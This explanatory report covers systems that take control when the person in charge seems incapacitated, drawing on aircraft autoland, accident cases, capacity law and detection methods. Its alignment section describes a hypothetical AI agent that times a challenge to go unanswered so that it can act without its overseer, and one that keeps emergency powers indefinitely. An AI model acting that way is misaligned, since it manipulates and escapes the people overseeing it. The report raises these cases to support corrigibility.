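# When an AI system should take control because the person in charge appears incapacitated

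## Machines that act when the person in charge stops responding

Some automated systems take control of a vehicle when the person responsible for it stops responding. The best-known case is in aviation, where emergency autoland in light aircraft picks an airport, flies there and lands without a pilot. Emergency stop functions in cars are simpler and halt the car if the driver stops reacting. AI systems that work on someone's behalf for hours or days raise the same problem, because the person instructing them may fall ill or drop out of contact while the work continues.

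On the morning of 25 October 1999, a chartered Learjet 35 left Orlando, Florida, for Dallas with two pilots and four passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Brief*. At 9:27, as the aircraft passed 23,200 feet, the first officer acknowledged a clearance to climb to 39,000 feet, and her speech was normal. Six minutes and 20 seconds later, a controller told the crew to change radio frequency and got no answer. The controller called five more times over the next four and a half minutes. The aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude, strayed from its course and continued north-west, at one point reaching 48,900 feet. Almost four hours after take-off, an engine stopped, most likely for lack of fuel. The jet stalled, spiralled down and hit a field near Aberdeen, South Dakota, killing all six people on board.

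The cabin had lost pressure and the pilots had not received enough oxygen in time, but the NTSB could not establish why either happened. If the cabin would not hold pressure, the flight manual called for oxygen masks and an emergency descent, which takes about two and three-quarter minutes from 45,000 to 15,000 feet. But the pilots had very little time to think of doing this. The investigators cited research that found that after a rapid loss of pressure at about 30,000 feet, as little as eight seconds without extra oxygen could significantly impair a person's thinking.

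The autopilot kept working and held the aircraft on nearly the same track for most of the flight, probably on a heading that someone had selected before losing consciousness. It did not detect that the pilots had stopped flying, and it had no function for choosing an airport and landing there. It disengaged only after the aircraft stalled, when nobody in the cockpit was able to take over.

Phil Straub, who now runs the aviation division of the avionics manufacturer Garmin, was a software engineer there at the time of the crash. He later told the trade magazine ATW that he had wondered then whether it had to happen. The Air Current, another trade publication, calls the accident the "direct inspiration" for Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which was first certified in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported one recorded activation of the system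 in real operations by then.

### Signs, inferences and two kinds of error

Investigators used the unanswered calls, the missed altitude and the wrong course to infer that the Learjet's pilots had lost consciousness. This evidence was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. About three minutes before the first unanswered call, the aircraft turned slightly to the right, probably because someone had moved the autopilot's heading knob. The NTSB could not tell whether the movement was intentional. A monitor that checked only for control inputs would have recorded it as a sign that a pilot was conscious. Later, fighter pilots flew alongside and found the windshields opaque. One manoeuvred in front of the jet and saw no reaction, but still said it "could be just a dark cockpit".

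An automatic system has less evidence of a person's condition than a fighter pilot at close range. It receives steering inputs, button presses, answers to prompts, or silence, and cannot observe the condition directly. A person is *unresponsive* if they give no answer to a signal that requires one, and *incapacitated* if they have lost the ability to do the task in hand safely. Unresponsiveness is evidence of incapacitation, but a pilot whose radio has failed is unresponsive to the controller and still able to fly. The *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice to pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reflects this distinction by describing autoland as a response to "suspected pilot incapacitation".

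Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, put this kind of inference into a simple model of a car that can brake by itself. The computer makes two judgements, and either can be wrong: whether the traffic situation is unsafe, and whether the driver is failing to act. If the errors are independent, then in an emergency with an inactive driver the chance that the car brakes as it should is

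P(judged unsafe | unsafe) × P(judged inactive | inactive).

If two judgements were each right 95% of the time, hypothetically, the intervention would be right about 90% of the time. The model also shows why inactivity alone is weak evidence of incapacity. A driver who doesn't brake on a clear road is driving correctly. If the computer misreads the traffic there, it will brake when it shouldn't, even if it reads the driver accurately.

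The same logic applies to a system that must decide whether a person is fit to continue. The person either can or cannot do the task, and the system either intervenes or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person is capable | The person is incapacitated |
|---|---|---|
| **The system takes over** | Wrong takeover (false positive): it displaces someone who could have acted | Correct takeover: it does what the person no longer can |
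| **The system does not take over** | Correct restraint: the person stays in control | Missed takeover (false negative): nobody fit is in control |

A takeover that comes too late to help counts as missed. The Learjet belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, although no system on board could have done better.

Autoland's first real use was a wrong takeover by the definition in the table (top left), because the pilots were able to act. The Air Current reported that on 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet out of Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged by itself, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Both pilots were conscious throughout. They had put on their oxygen masks at once and then chose to leave the system on. The takeover harmed nobody, and the pilots could have cancelled it. "Wrong"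 here describes the system's inference about the person. The harm a wrong inference does depends on what the system does next and whether the person can stop it.

Designers can reduce either error, but doing so usually increases the other. A system that waits for more evidence will take control from fewer capable people but will act too late for more incapacitated ones.

### Terms

The *principal* is the person or body that a system acts for and takes instructions from. For example, a pilot is the principal of the aircraft's autopilot. In a *takeover*, the system starts to decide and act in the principal's place without being told to at that moment, as when a car steers itself to the hard shoulder after its driver has ignored a series of warnings. An *override* is an action the person takes to cancel the takeover and regain control. In an aircraft with autoland, pushing a button once is enough.

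The *safe default* is the state in which a system does least harm when nobody directs it, such as a car stopped at the roadside with its hazard lights on. An aircraft in flight must land to reach such a state, so autoland has to do much more than a car's emergency stop.

In AI safety theory, *corrigibility* means that an AI system accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and does not work against them. For example, an AI agent halfway through reorganising a company's files is corrigible if it stops when the operator orders it to and has done nothing beforehand to make the order harder to give.

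### Incapacity and disagreement

Whether an automatic landing is a takeover depends on who decided on it. Crews routinely choose to let airliners land themselves in very poor visibility. Emergency autoland also has a button, and a pilot who feels ill and presses it has switched on a piece of automation. If a passenger presses it, a person has judged the pilot unfit, so the system doesn't have to. The problem arises when the system activates on its own, because it must then infer from the signs that the pilot is incapacitated.

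Automatic emergency braking also acts without being asked, but it doesn't assess whether the driver is fit to drive. The car brakes for a second or two because the driver hasn't, and the driver remains in charge before and after.

Overruling a capable person is different from acting for one who has stopped responding. Inagaki and Sheridan give the example of a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The machine can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel but let a driver who insists push through, or block the manoeuvre completely. In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, the computer never misread the traffic or the driver. Its interventions prevented accidents that warnings did not, because drivers sometimes disregarded the warnings. The drivers were happy with a car that braked when they had failed to, but did not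 fully accept one that blocked their lane change, although it too made them safer. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they cannot do or have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want.

These attitudes come from alert people in a simulator and do not settle which arrangement is right. But doctors have a duty to draw a similar line. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagine a patient who is bedridden but alert. His doctor is confident that he needs an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires his consent, and she expects him to refuse. She must still ask him and abide by his answer, even if she is certain that he is choosing badly, because being mistaken does not take away his authority over his own treatment.

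Distinguishing incapacity from bad judgment is harder for a machine because it has to infer incapacity from behaviour, which includes bad decisions. Erratic flying is one of autoland's triggers, but according to the FAA, the system first stabilises the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds, then activates only if there is no input. A pilot who responds therefore keeps control without having to justify the manoeuvre. The check can miss an incapacitated pilot, since a confused pilot may also respond. Treating a sufficiently strange decision as proof of unfitness would close that gap, but it would also erase the distinction between incapacity and bad judgment, making any serious disagreement with the person in charge grounds for a takeover.

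### Why alignment theory cares

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and corrigibility is a safeguard in case developers get something wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues listed in 2015. For instance, the agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button and must not stop people from pressing it.

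Suppose an AI system may act without its overseer, the person who monitors and can correct it, whenever it judges the overseer unfit. The overseer then has authority only as long as the system judges them fit. This is a poor basis for authority because correction matters most when the system's goals or beliefs are faulty, and a faulty system is the most likely to mistake a sound order for a symptom of confusion. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on AI systems that learn what people want by observing them, makes the related point that shutdown buttons exist for cases where every other assurance has failed, including cases where the system is ignoring its operators. If the system can disqualify the person operating the button, the button won't work in those cases.

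Even a system that reads the evidence of incapacity correctly may be able to produce that evidence itself. A *challenge* is a prompt that a capable person should answer within a set time. An agent that wanted to act without oversight could send one at three in the morning with a five-minute deadline, and the person would in fact fail to respond. *Human Control* (2023) defines corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. A challenge timed to go unanswered would violate the second part of that definition while appearing to respect the first.

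Permitting an AI system to act without its overseer therefore gives it a way around oversight. But if the system is never allowed to act without its overseer, people can die. Critch and Krueger observe that simply ceasing to control a car or an aircraft may be extremely unsafe, so people generally want a shutdown to hand control safely to humans or other AI systems. On the Learjet, however, there was nobody to take over.

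They also warn that too much deference could be catastrophic, for example if an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid obeys one person's decision to shut it down. That case is harder than the Learjet because the person is awake and has given an order. A system that refused would be overruling that person, and incapacity would not justify the refusal unless there were separate grounds for thinking the person unfit.

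Autoland avoids much of this difficulty because it can do little with the control it takes beyond landing the aircraft and shutting down the engines. A general-purpose AI with access to email, money and computer code could do much more while its overseer is absent, and some of it would be hard to undo. The aircraft case therefore supports a similar permission for AI only to the extent that the AI is similarly limited. One way to impose such limits is *advance authorisation*, in which the principal, while still capable, permits a stated takeover under stated conditions. The system then has less to decide, though it must still judge whether the conditions hold.

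Designers of such a system must define incapacity and decide who may declare it before they can identify which signals could detect it. Because detection is imperfect, they must set a threshold for taking control by weighing wrong takeovers against missed ones. They must also choose how much control the system takes and how the person gets it back. Regulators have to approve the system, as they have done for cars and aircraft, and accident records can help check how often it would have helped. Two questions remain for AI: whether a system with this permission can still be corrigible, and what a general-purpose AI should do when its overseer does not answer.

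## Deciding what counts as incapacity and who may declare it

*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, defines incapacitation in two ways. The medical definition covers "any reduction in medical fitness" that is "likely to jeopardize flight safety". The operational definition covers "any physiological or psychological state or situation that adversely affects performance". The operational definition is useful because smoke or a laser beam can disable a healthy pilot, and because crew members who see a colleague flying badly often cannot tell whether the cause is a mild seizure, exhaustion or a serious personal worry.

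A machine also has trouble identifying causes, which favours ICAO's operational definition, but that definition is much too broad to trigger a takeover. It would cover a worried pilot who reacts half a second late. Defining incapacity as performance below what the task in hand safely requires is narrower, and the machine still doesn't need to identify the cause.

### Kinds of incapacity

*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) examines a proposal for one airline pilot to fly the cruise alone while the other rests. Because nobody would be watching the pilot at the controls, the aircraft would have to detect incapacity. The report classifies incapacity as total or partial, and as obvious or subtle. A totally incapacitated pilot cannot perform any task, while a partially incapacitated one can still do some tasks but not everything the flight requires.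 A colleague would notice obvious incapacity at once, but subtle incapacity may show only as slow reactions or poor judgement. Onset also matters, because an illness that starts with nausea or chest pain may leave the pilot time to hand over, whereas a stroke comes without warning.

| Example | Total or partial | Obvious or subtle | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | Total | Obvious to someone alongside | Sudden |
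| Epileptic seizure | Total | Obvious if there are convulsions | Sudden |
| Sleep | Total while it lasts | Subtle at first | Usually gradual |
| Hypoxia (lack of oxygen) | Partial, then total | Subtle | Gradual, or within seconds if pressure fails suddenly |
| Alcohol | Usually partial | Often subtle | Gradual, often before the journey starts |
| Panic attack | Partial or total | Usually obvious | Sudden |
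| Disoriented or obstinate pilot who can still move and talk | Partial | Subtle | Often a pattern over days or weeks |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Rutten and colleagues classify panic attacks as total incapacity but also note that a pilot having an anxiety attack may be able to report it, which a totally incapacitated pilot could not do.

How obvious incapacity is depends on the observer. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* gives the example of a pilot who silently loses consciousness during an approach but stays upright in the seat. The other pilot may notice nothing until the unconscious pilot misses an expected action. An aircraft with no camera or pulse sensor always has to rely on missed actions. If the autopilot is flying and the pilot has nothing to do for 20 minutes, the aircraft cannot detect during that time whether the pilot is daydreaming or in cardiac arrest.

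ICAO calls the bottom row of the table cognitive incapacitation. The term covers pilots who can still move and talk but are confused, mentally unfit or "obstinate". The most difficult case is a captain, who outranks the person best placed to notice. One co-pilot told a NASA reporting scheme that a captain had twice descended through his assigned altitude, by 400 feet and by 500, while the co-pilot called out the error. The captain also missed several radio calls, as if he hadn't heard them. Such behaviour usually forms a pattern that colleagues can see when they fly with the same captain for a month, but that a monitor can't detect if it starts afresh on every flight.

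"Obstinate" is an odd word to include in ICAO's description of incapacity, because an obstinate captain, unlike a disoriented one, may have lost no ability and only disagree with his colleagues.

### Four hard cases

On 4 November 2023 the pilot of a Gulfstream 695A, on the way to map bushfires in Queensland, stopped answering air traffic control. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Pilot incapacitation, loss of control and collision with terrain involving Gulfstream 695A* (2025), found that the cabin was probably not holding its pressure and that the pilot was almost certainly hypoxic. When an air traffic control manager reached the pilot by mobile phone, the pilot's speech was slow and flat, and the controllers started their emergency procedure for a hypoxic pilot. About ten minutes later a nearby military crew contacted the pilot and relayed that operations were normal, and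 the controllers cancelled the emergency soon afterwards. A controller then asked the pilot, as an extra check, to confirm that the oxygen system was working, and the pilot replied "affirm".

Over the next few minutes the pilot repeated the same clearance four times, stumbled over the name "Cloncurry" and gave a wrong place name before correcting it. The radio signal was weak, which could have explained some of the repetition. About half an hour after the "affirm", the aircraft spun into the ground, killing the pilot and two camera operators.

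This pilot was incapacitated but still responded to calls, whereas a healthy pilot with a broken radio would not respond. A trained pilot can say "affirm" out of habit, so the word shows little more than that the pilot is conscious. The repeated clearance was better evidence because it suggested that the pilot could not retain information. If incapacity means being unable to do the task, a good challenge should use some of the same abilities, for instance by having the pilot enter a new altitude and read it back. The controllers had a procedure for acting on their suspicion, but the ATSB found that their checklist contained no guidance on ending the emergency response.

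Sleep is hard to classify as incapacity because it is easily reversed. In July 2020 the pilot of a Cessna near Brisbane was out of contact for 40 minutes. The ATSB's *Pilot uncontactable for 40 minutes fell asleep due to fatigue* attributes the silence to sleep, brought on by fatigue and mild hypoxia. Rutten and colleagues consider a pilot who falls asleep from excessive fatigue fully incapacitated, which is right for as long as the sleep lasts. But a loud noise might be enough to restore a sleeping driver's ability to drive, so a system has to estimate whether that ability can return before it is needed. At 120 kilometres an hour a car travels 100 metres in three seconds, so a driver asleep on a bend is incapacitated for every practical purpose, whereas a pilot asleep in level cruise with the autopilot on may have many minutes to wake. People are often groggy and disoriented on waking, so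 opening their eyes is not enough to show that they can take the controls.

The co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 had all the abilities he needed to fly the plane, but it crashed on 24 March 2015, killing all 150 people on board. According to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the captain left the cockpit during the cruise, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. *A320, en-route Alpes-de-Haute-Provence France, 2015* quotes the investigators' preliminary conclusion that he acted intentionally and did not open the door, although others knocked and asked for access by keypad and interphone. Controllers got no reply. DW's *Germanwings crash* reported that his breathing on the cockpit recording stayed steady throughout the descent.

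Rutten and colleagues include suicide among the mental causes of incapacitation. This is defensible under ICAO's medical definition, since the investigators described the pilot's symptoms as consistent with a psychotic depressive episode. But he was still able to fly safely, and he used his skill to crash the aircraft.

If the co-pilot's silence on the radio had triggered an automatic landing, he could have cancelled it by pushing a button. Stopping him would have required a takeover that nobody in the cockpit could override, which would also prevent a capable pilot from stepping in when the system was wrong. The cockpit door poses a similar dilemma. Euronews' *germanwings crash bea calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that the investigators recommended no change to the rule that crews can lock the door against the cabin, arguing that no system can prevent threats from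 both inside and outside.

The fourth case was a conflict between two pilots. On 30 September 2026, flydubai flight 1073 from Dubai to Tel Aviv dived twice, once falling more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds, according to Reuters' *What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026). Nine days later, the attorney-general of the United Arab Emirates said that the co-pilot had struck the captain on the head with an emergency axe and planned to crash into the airport terminal, as Xinhua's *UAE says flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport* (2026) reports. Another captain, who was on board to fly the return leg, entered the cockpit and subdued the co-pilot with help from a cabin crew member and passengers. He and his own co-pilot then landed the aircraft in Saudi Arabia.

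Some details remain unsettled. One passenger told reporters he had steadied the aircraft himself after the struggle. *flydubai incident probe* (Pavithran, 2026) describes the suspect's confession as alleged and notes that prosecutors were still examining recordings and technical reports.

If the attorney-general's account is correct, the rightful captain was lying injured and the person able to use the controls had attacked him. A rule that gives control to whoever responds would have favoured the attacker. Even a perfect test of fitness would not have been enough, because the attacker might have passed it and the captain might have failed. An override button can't identify who pressed it or whether they had the right to. The people who resolved the conflict could see the cockpit and judge who was attacking whom.

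### How the law declares a person unfit

Lawyers have drawn similar lines for human decision-makers. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, everyone must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. The test concerns one decision at one time. A woman with dementia may be unable to manage her investments and quite able to choose where to live. She lacks capacity for a decision only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to do at least one of four things:

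- understand the relevant information
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate the decision.

Anyone who assesses the person in charge must first take all practicable steps to help her decide for herself. They must not conclude that she lacks capacity merely because her decision is unwise.

These tests separate the hard cases better than ICAO's definitions do. The Queensland pilot could communicate but was apparently failing to retain a clearance. A sleeping driver fails all four tests, but the duty to help requires trying to wake him first if there is time. An obstinate captain who understands a warning, weighs it and rejects it has capacity, however bad his decision is.

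The protection for unwise decisions does not fully carry over, because a patient who refuses an operation mostly risks her own life, while a captain who flies too low risks everyone's. This is a good reason to give somebody the power to stop a dangerous captain, but not a reason to call him incapacitated. An airline can suspend a reckless pilot without claiming that he is ill, but it then has to show that he was reckless.

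In the United States, Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment (1967) covers a president who is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". It doesn't define "unable" but sets a procedure instead. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments (eight if there are 15) send a written declaration to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. The vice president then immediately becomes acting president. Congress can by law give the department heads' role to another body, but the vice president must still join any declaration.

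The president can contest it by declaring in writing that no inability exists. He then resumes his powers unless the vice president and the same kind of majority declare him unable again within four days. In that case Congress must decide, and it has to assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session. It then has 21 days, and the vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of each house vote that the president is unable. The dispute can last up to 27 days from the president's challenge.

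Three features of this procedure are relevant to AI systems. The initial transfer is quick because it is provisional, while a lasting transfer needs far more agreement. The vice president, who gains power from the declaration, cannot make it alone. If Congress does nothing, the president gets his powers back.

But a procedure that depends on several people can also fail when the facts are clear. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, White House staff prepared the papers for a transfer of power. The vice president and cabinet never signed them, although Reagan was obviously and completely incapacitated while under general anaesthetic for surgery.

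A power of attorney lets people make some of these choices in advance. It authorises one person, the agent, to act for another, the principal. At common law the agent's authority ordinarily ended when the principal lost capacity, which was when it was most needed. Modern statutes allow it to continue, and a principal can also sign a power that takes effect only on incapacity, called a "springing" power in the US. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, the principal can name someone to determine that the incapacity has begun. If nobody named is available, a doctor or psychologist must examine the principal and certify the incapacity in writing.

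The same model law also treats people as incapacitated if they are missing or detained and therefore cannot manage their affairs, which allows someone else to act for them. A doctor cannot examine a missing person, so a lawyer, judge or suitable official decides whether the person is incapacitated.

A springing power is a clear example of advance authorisation, since the principal settles beforehand who may act, with what powers, on what trigger, and who may declare that the trigger has occurred. English law also requires the gravest powers to be given explicitly, so an attorney for health and welfare can decide about life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it. A pilot who takes off in an aircraft with autoland, knowing what triggers it, gives a similar permission, though the passengers may not have been consulted. Advance authorisation removes the objection that the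 system has seized a power nobody gave it, but it is harder to settle whether it also makes a takeover compatible with corrigibility.

### What a machine can settle in seconds

The law's example suggests that a designer has to specify which task the person must be unable to do, how strong the evidence must be, who makes the finding, how the person can contest it and when it lapses. A machine can apply some of these choices almost instantly if people have made them beforehand.

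The easiest part of defining incapacity is specifying which task the person cannot do. A driver may be too drowsy to steer but still able to say whether she wants an ambulance, so a car can take over the steering and brakes and leave that decision to her. An AI agent whose overseer is asleep can reasonably conclude that he cannot approve a payment now, but not that his earlier spending limit no longer applies.

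A machine can also compare evidence with a standard of proof in a fraction of a second, but the evidence alone doesn't determine how high that standard should be. That depends on the harm each kind of error would do. The law varies the standard with the situation. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a carer can act on a reasonable belief that someone lacks capacity, after taking reasonable steps to check, while a court settling a dispute needs proof on the balance of probabilities.

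Under what *Flight Crew Incapacitation* calls the "two communication" rule, airline pilots should strongly suspect subtle incapacity if a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two spoken communications, or to one if the flight has also departed significantly from its standard procedure or profile. A computer can easily time a silence and measure a deviation from course, but judging whether an answer is appropriate takes some understanding of the situation. The Queensland controllers misjudged this even though they could hear a human voice.

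An independent finding is much harder to get when the decision must be made in seconds. In a car, the same system usually determines that the driver is incapacitated and then takes over, combining roles that the Twenty-fifth Amendment divides among the vice president, the department heads and Congress. A second computer can check the first, but if both rely on the same camera, they may make the same mistake. A passenger with an emergency button is a more independent check. There is little excuse for letting the system make the finding alone when the work can safely wait an hour, as much office work can, because the system has time to contact a second person.

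A pilot can contest a takeover faster than any of these laws allow, because an override takes effect at once. But a few seconds is too short for a fair hearing on whether the person pressing the button is fit. A designer can make the system honour every override, in keeping with the legal presumption of capacity, but a confused or hostile pilot will then sometimes cancel a takeover that was needed. The designer could instead require the pilot to pass a test first, but a capable person may fail it under stress or run out of time.

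The finding of incapacity should lapse when the person recovers, but a machine can detect a button press before it can confirm recovery. A pilot who revives as the aircraft descends into thicker air may be able to press a button while still confused. A takeover also shouldn't expire automatically after ten minutes, because the pilot might still be unconscious. For an AI agent with access to a company's accounts, the danger is that the takeover lasts too long. If its extra powers last until the overseer answers, it could keep them indefinitely if no answer comes. Those powers should expire on a date that the principal set in advance, leaving the agent in a safe default if nobody renews them.

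## Detecting incapacity

On an airliner, the second pilot can detect incapacity by seeing closed eyes, noticing an odd control input, or asking a question if something seems wrong. An AI system can use four kinds of evidence: whether the person is doing anything, the state of the person's body, the behaviour of the vehicle, and the person's response to a prompt.

Rutten and colleagues wrote their November 2024 report for a research project run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It reviews methods for detecting incapacity and includes a survey of pilots. The report concerns flights on which one pilot would be alone at the controls during cruise, for two to two and a half hours at a time.

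### Absence of activity

The oldest detectors are on trains. A dead man's handle requires the driver to keep a handle or pedal pressed, and the train brakes if the pressure stops. This works if the driver's hand or foot falls away, but a slumped body can hold a pedal down. Rutten and colleagues cite the 2003 accident at Waterfall, Australia, where a foot pedal stayed active although the driver was incapacitated.

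A vigilance device requires a train driver to make a fresh movement at regular intervals. If the driver does nothing for too long, a warning sounds, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the train brakes. But drivers can learn to make the movement automatically while paying little attention to the track, and repeating it all day can injure muscles and joints.

Ships have a similar device called a bridge watch alarm, which the officer on watch has to reset every 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting. If the officer doesn't reset it, a light comes on. An alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and another sounds in the quarters of the captain or a back-up officer 15 seconds after that. The device summons someone who can see whether the officer is ill, asleep or out of the room, but it doesn't steer or stop the ship.

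Some airliners time their pilots' inactivity. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor measures how long it has been since a pilot last used certain switches or a radio microphone button. After a set time, the cockpit displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE". The message does not appear below 20,000 feet, in a climb or with the flaps out, so the monitor cannot alert anyone to an inactive pilot during an approach. Airbus was developing a similar monitor in the early 2000s to detect fatigue. A study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that measuring control inputs alone was not enough and that it might also need to measure eye movements.

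In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, the EASA project's concluding study, Zon and Roelen (2025) point out that nobody expects a pilot to touch anything for long stretches of the cruise. An inactivity timer short enough to catch a cardiac arrest quickly would therefore also go off for healthy pilots.

Software could look for illogical inputs as well as missing ones, which might reveal that a pilot is confused. But it can assess only the inputs it receives. Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026) warn in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* that it may miss a slow decline when a pilot seldom needs to intervene.

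### The body

Sensors on or near the body can collect evidence even when the person has nothing to do. Cameras are the least intrusive. They can track gaze, blinking, head movement and the percentage of time that the eyelids are closed, a common measure of drowsiness. Sunglasses, changing light and naturally droopy eyelids can spoil the measurement, and a fixed camera can't see the eyes when the person looks away. A camera that relied on detecting a slumped head would also miss the pilot in ICAO's example who loses consciousness but stays upright.

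A missing heartbeat would be much stronger evidence if the sensor were reliable. Chest electrodes give the most accurate signal, but movement disturbs it, and talking can too. Wristbands are more comfortable but less accurate. Engineers have also tried measuring the pulse with video of the face and sensors in the seat. *Cardiac Monitoring with Textile Capacitive Electrodes in Driving Applications* (2025) examines fabric electrodes as an alternative to conventional ones, which need direct contact with the skin. Whichever sensor it uses, the system has to distinguish a stopped heart from a lost signal. Subtler changes in heart rate are harder to interpret because they must be compared with a baseline from the same person, usually recorded over about five minutes of sitting still.

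Brain activity is the most direct indicator of incapacity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the head and can distinguish concentration from dozing. The more elaborate versions need gel and a long set-up, and electromagnetic fields interfere with them. Anaesthetists already use a simplified form to check how deeply a patient is anaesthetised, but Rutten and colleagues note that its algorithm is not designed to detect unconsciousness and would need considerable development and testing before it could be used in a cockpit. Near-infrared sensors, which measure oxygen in the brain's blood supply, are less prone to interference but respond more slowly.

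These sensors force a severe trade-off between false alarms and delay. Rutten and colleagues say that a detector strict enough to avoid false alarms about healthy pilots can't reliably detect incapacity until a pilot has been "sleeping (or dead) for several minutes". People may also refuse to wear the equipment. Zon and Roelen rule out heart and brain electrodes because pilots would not accept them. European privacy law may also forbid airlines to collect any medical data from their pilots.

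Some published performance figures are very high. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario* (2025) lists an accuracy of 99.86% for a health monitor that uses six wearable sensors. Another system scored 100% with electrodes on the skin, 96.67% with sensors in a cushion and 98.08% with sensors in a car seat. The second system's figures compare ways of picking up a heart signal and don't show that a car could recognise a heart attack.

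*A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) explains why accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is misleading for rare events. A detector that never raised an alarm would be almost perfectly accurate, since almost everyone at the controls is well. Judging a detector also requires its *sensitivity*, the share of real incapacitations it catches, and its *false-alarm rate*, how often it reports a capable person as incapacitated. The list of driver monitors gives neither figure.

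### The vehicle and the cabin

Many cars estimate drowsiness from steering, speed and lane position, which are easy to measure without a camera watching the driver. This evidence relates directly to danger, but it often comes late, because a car that is drifting out of its lane may be seconds from a crash.

A vehicle can keep moving normally after the person controlling it loses consciousness. A Learjet's autopilot held a nearly constant track with nobody conscious on board, and a car with good lane-keeping could drive straight for a while with an unconscious driver. A designer can't count on the car slowing down, either. An earlier study of drivers who had a cardiac arrest found that most of their vehicles had been moving slowly, and suggested that their feet might have come off the accelerator. But *Factors Influencing Multi-vehicle Collisions Following Sudden Fatal Health Problems in Drivers*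 (2025) found that 37% of the collisions it examined in Japan happened at more than 40 kilometres an hour.

Turbulence, a gust of wind or a driver avoiding a pothole can also cause erratic movement. The movement is stronger evidence of incapacity when the system can rule out such causes and the person does not correct the deviation.

An aircraft can detect low cabin pressure, a cause of incapacity, before the pilot shows any effect. Above 35,000 feet, a pilot who suddenly loses cabin pressure has only about 15 seconds of useful consciousness, so a system that waited 15 seconds for the pilot to respond to a prompt would use up all of that time. Airbus, Dassault and Garmin all offer systems that monitor the pressure and start an emergency descent automatically. A descent is usually the right response whether or not the pilots are conscious, so the system doesn't need to judge their condition.

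Landing the plane without the pilots is harder to justify from a cabin pressure reading alone, because the reading does not show whether they put their masks on in time, as both pilots of the King Air near Aspen did. A pressure sensor also cannot detect a stroke or a seizure.

### Challenge and response

The main problem with inactivity timers is that a capable pilot may have no reason to act. A challenge solves this by giving the pilot a signal to answer. It needs only a light, a sound and a button, with no camera or medical data. Zon and Roelen suggest that timely detection might require a challenge.

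How much a result shows depends on how often people in each condition would produce it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a capable pilot misses one challenge in 1,000, a confused pilot misses one in 10, and an unconscious pilot misses all of them. Silence is then far more likely from the unconscious pilot than from the capable one:

P(silence | unconscious) / P(silence | capable) = 1 / 0.001 = 1,000.

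An answer, however, hardly separates the capable pilot from the confused one:

P(answer | capable) / P(answer | confused) = 0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

This is why a challenge is the strongest cheap test for total incapacity and a weak one for subtle incapacity. Pressing a lit button, like the Queensland pilot's "affirm", takes little more than being awake and having a habit. (Silence alone does not make unconsciousness 1,000 times as likely as capacity, because unconscious pilots are so rare to begin with.)

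Capable people also miss challenges. A pilot dealing with an engine fire may ignore a flashing light, and one with a faulty headset won't hear a spoken question. Repeating the challenge helps only if whatever caused the first silence has gone, so a second prompt through the same faulty headset adds little evidence of incapacity. A prompt through another channel, such as a loud horn or a vibrating seat, would be more informative.

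Frequent challenges can detect a collapse quickly, but they are tiresome. Zon and Roelen want a monitor to perform as well as a colleague. They take their benchmark from a 1971 simulator study by Harper and two co-authors, in which pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a simulated case of subtle incapacity. A system could match that average for a collapse by issuing a challenge every two and a half minutes and allowing 15 seconds for a reply. A pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait an average of 75 seconds for the next challenge, so the system would raise the alarm after an average of 90 seconds. But it would interrupt a healthy pilot about 60 times during two and a half hours alone at the controls, which could encourage automatic responses. It would also still be worse than a colleague at detecting the subtle incapacity simulated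 in Harper's study.

Alternatively, a member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. A collapse would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and the method would not work on cargo flights, which have no cabin crew. The crew member could ask the pilot questions, but Zon and Roelen doubt that this would work well if the questions were the same each time.

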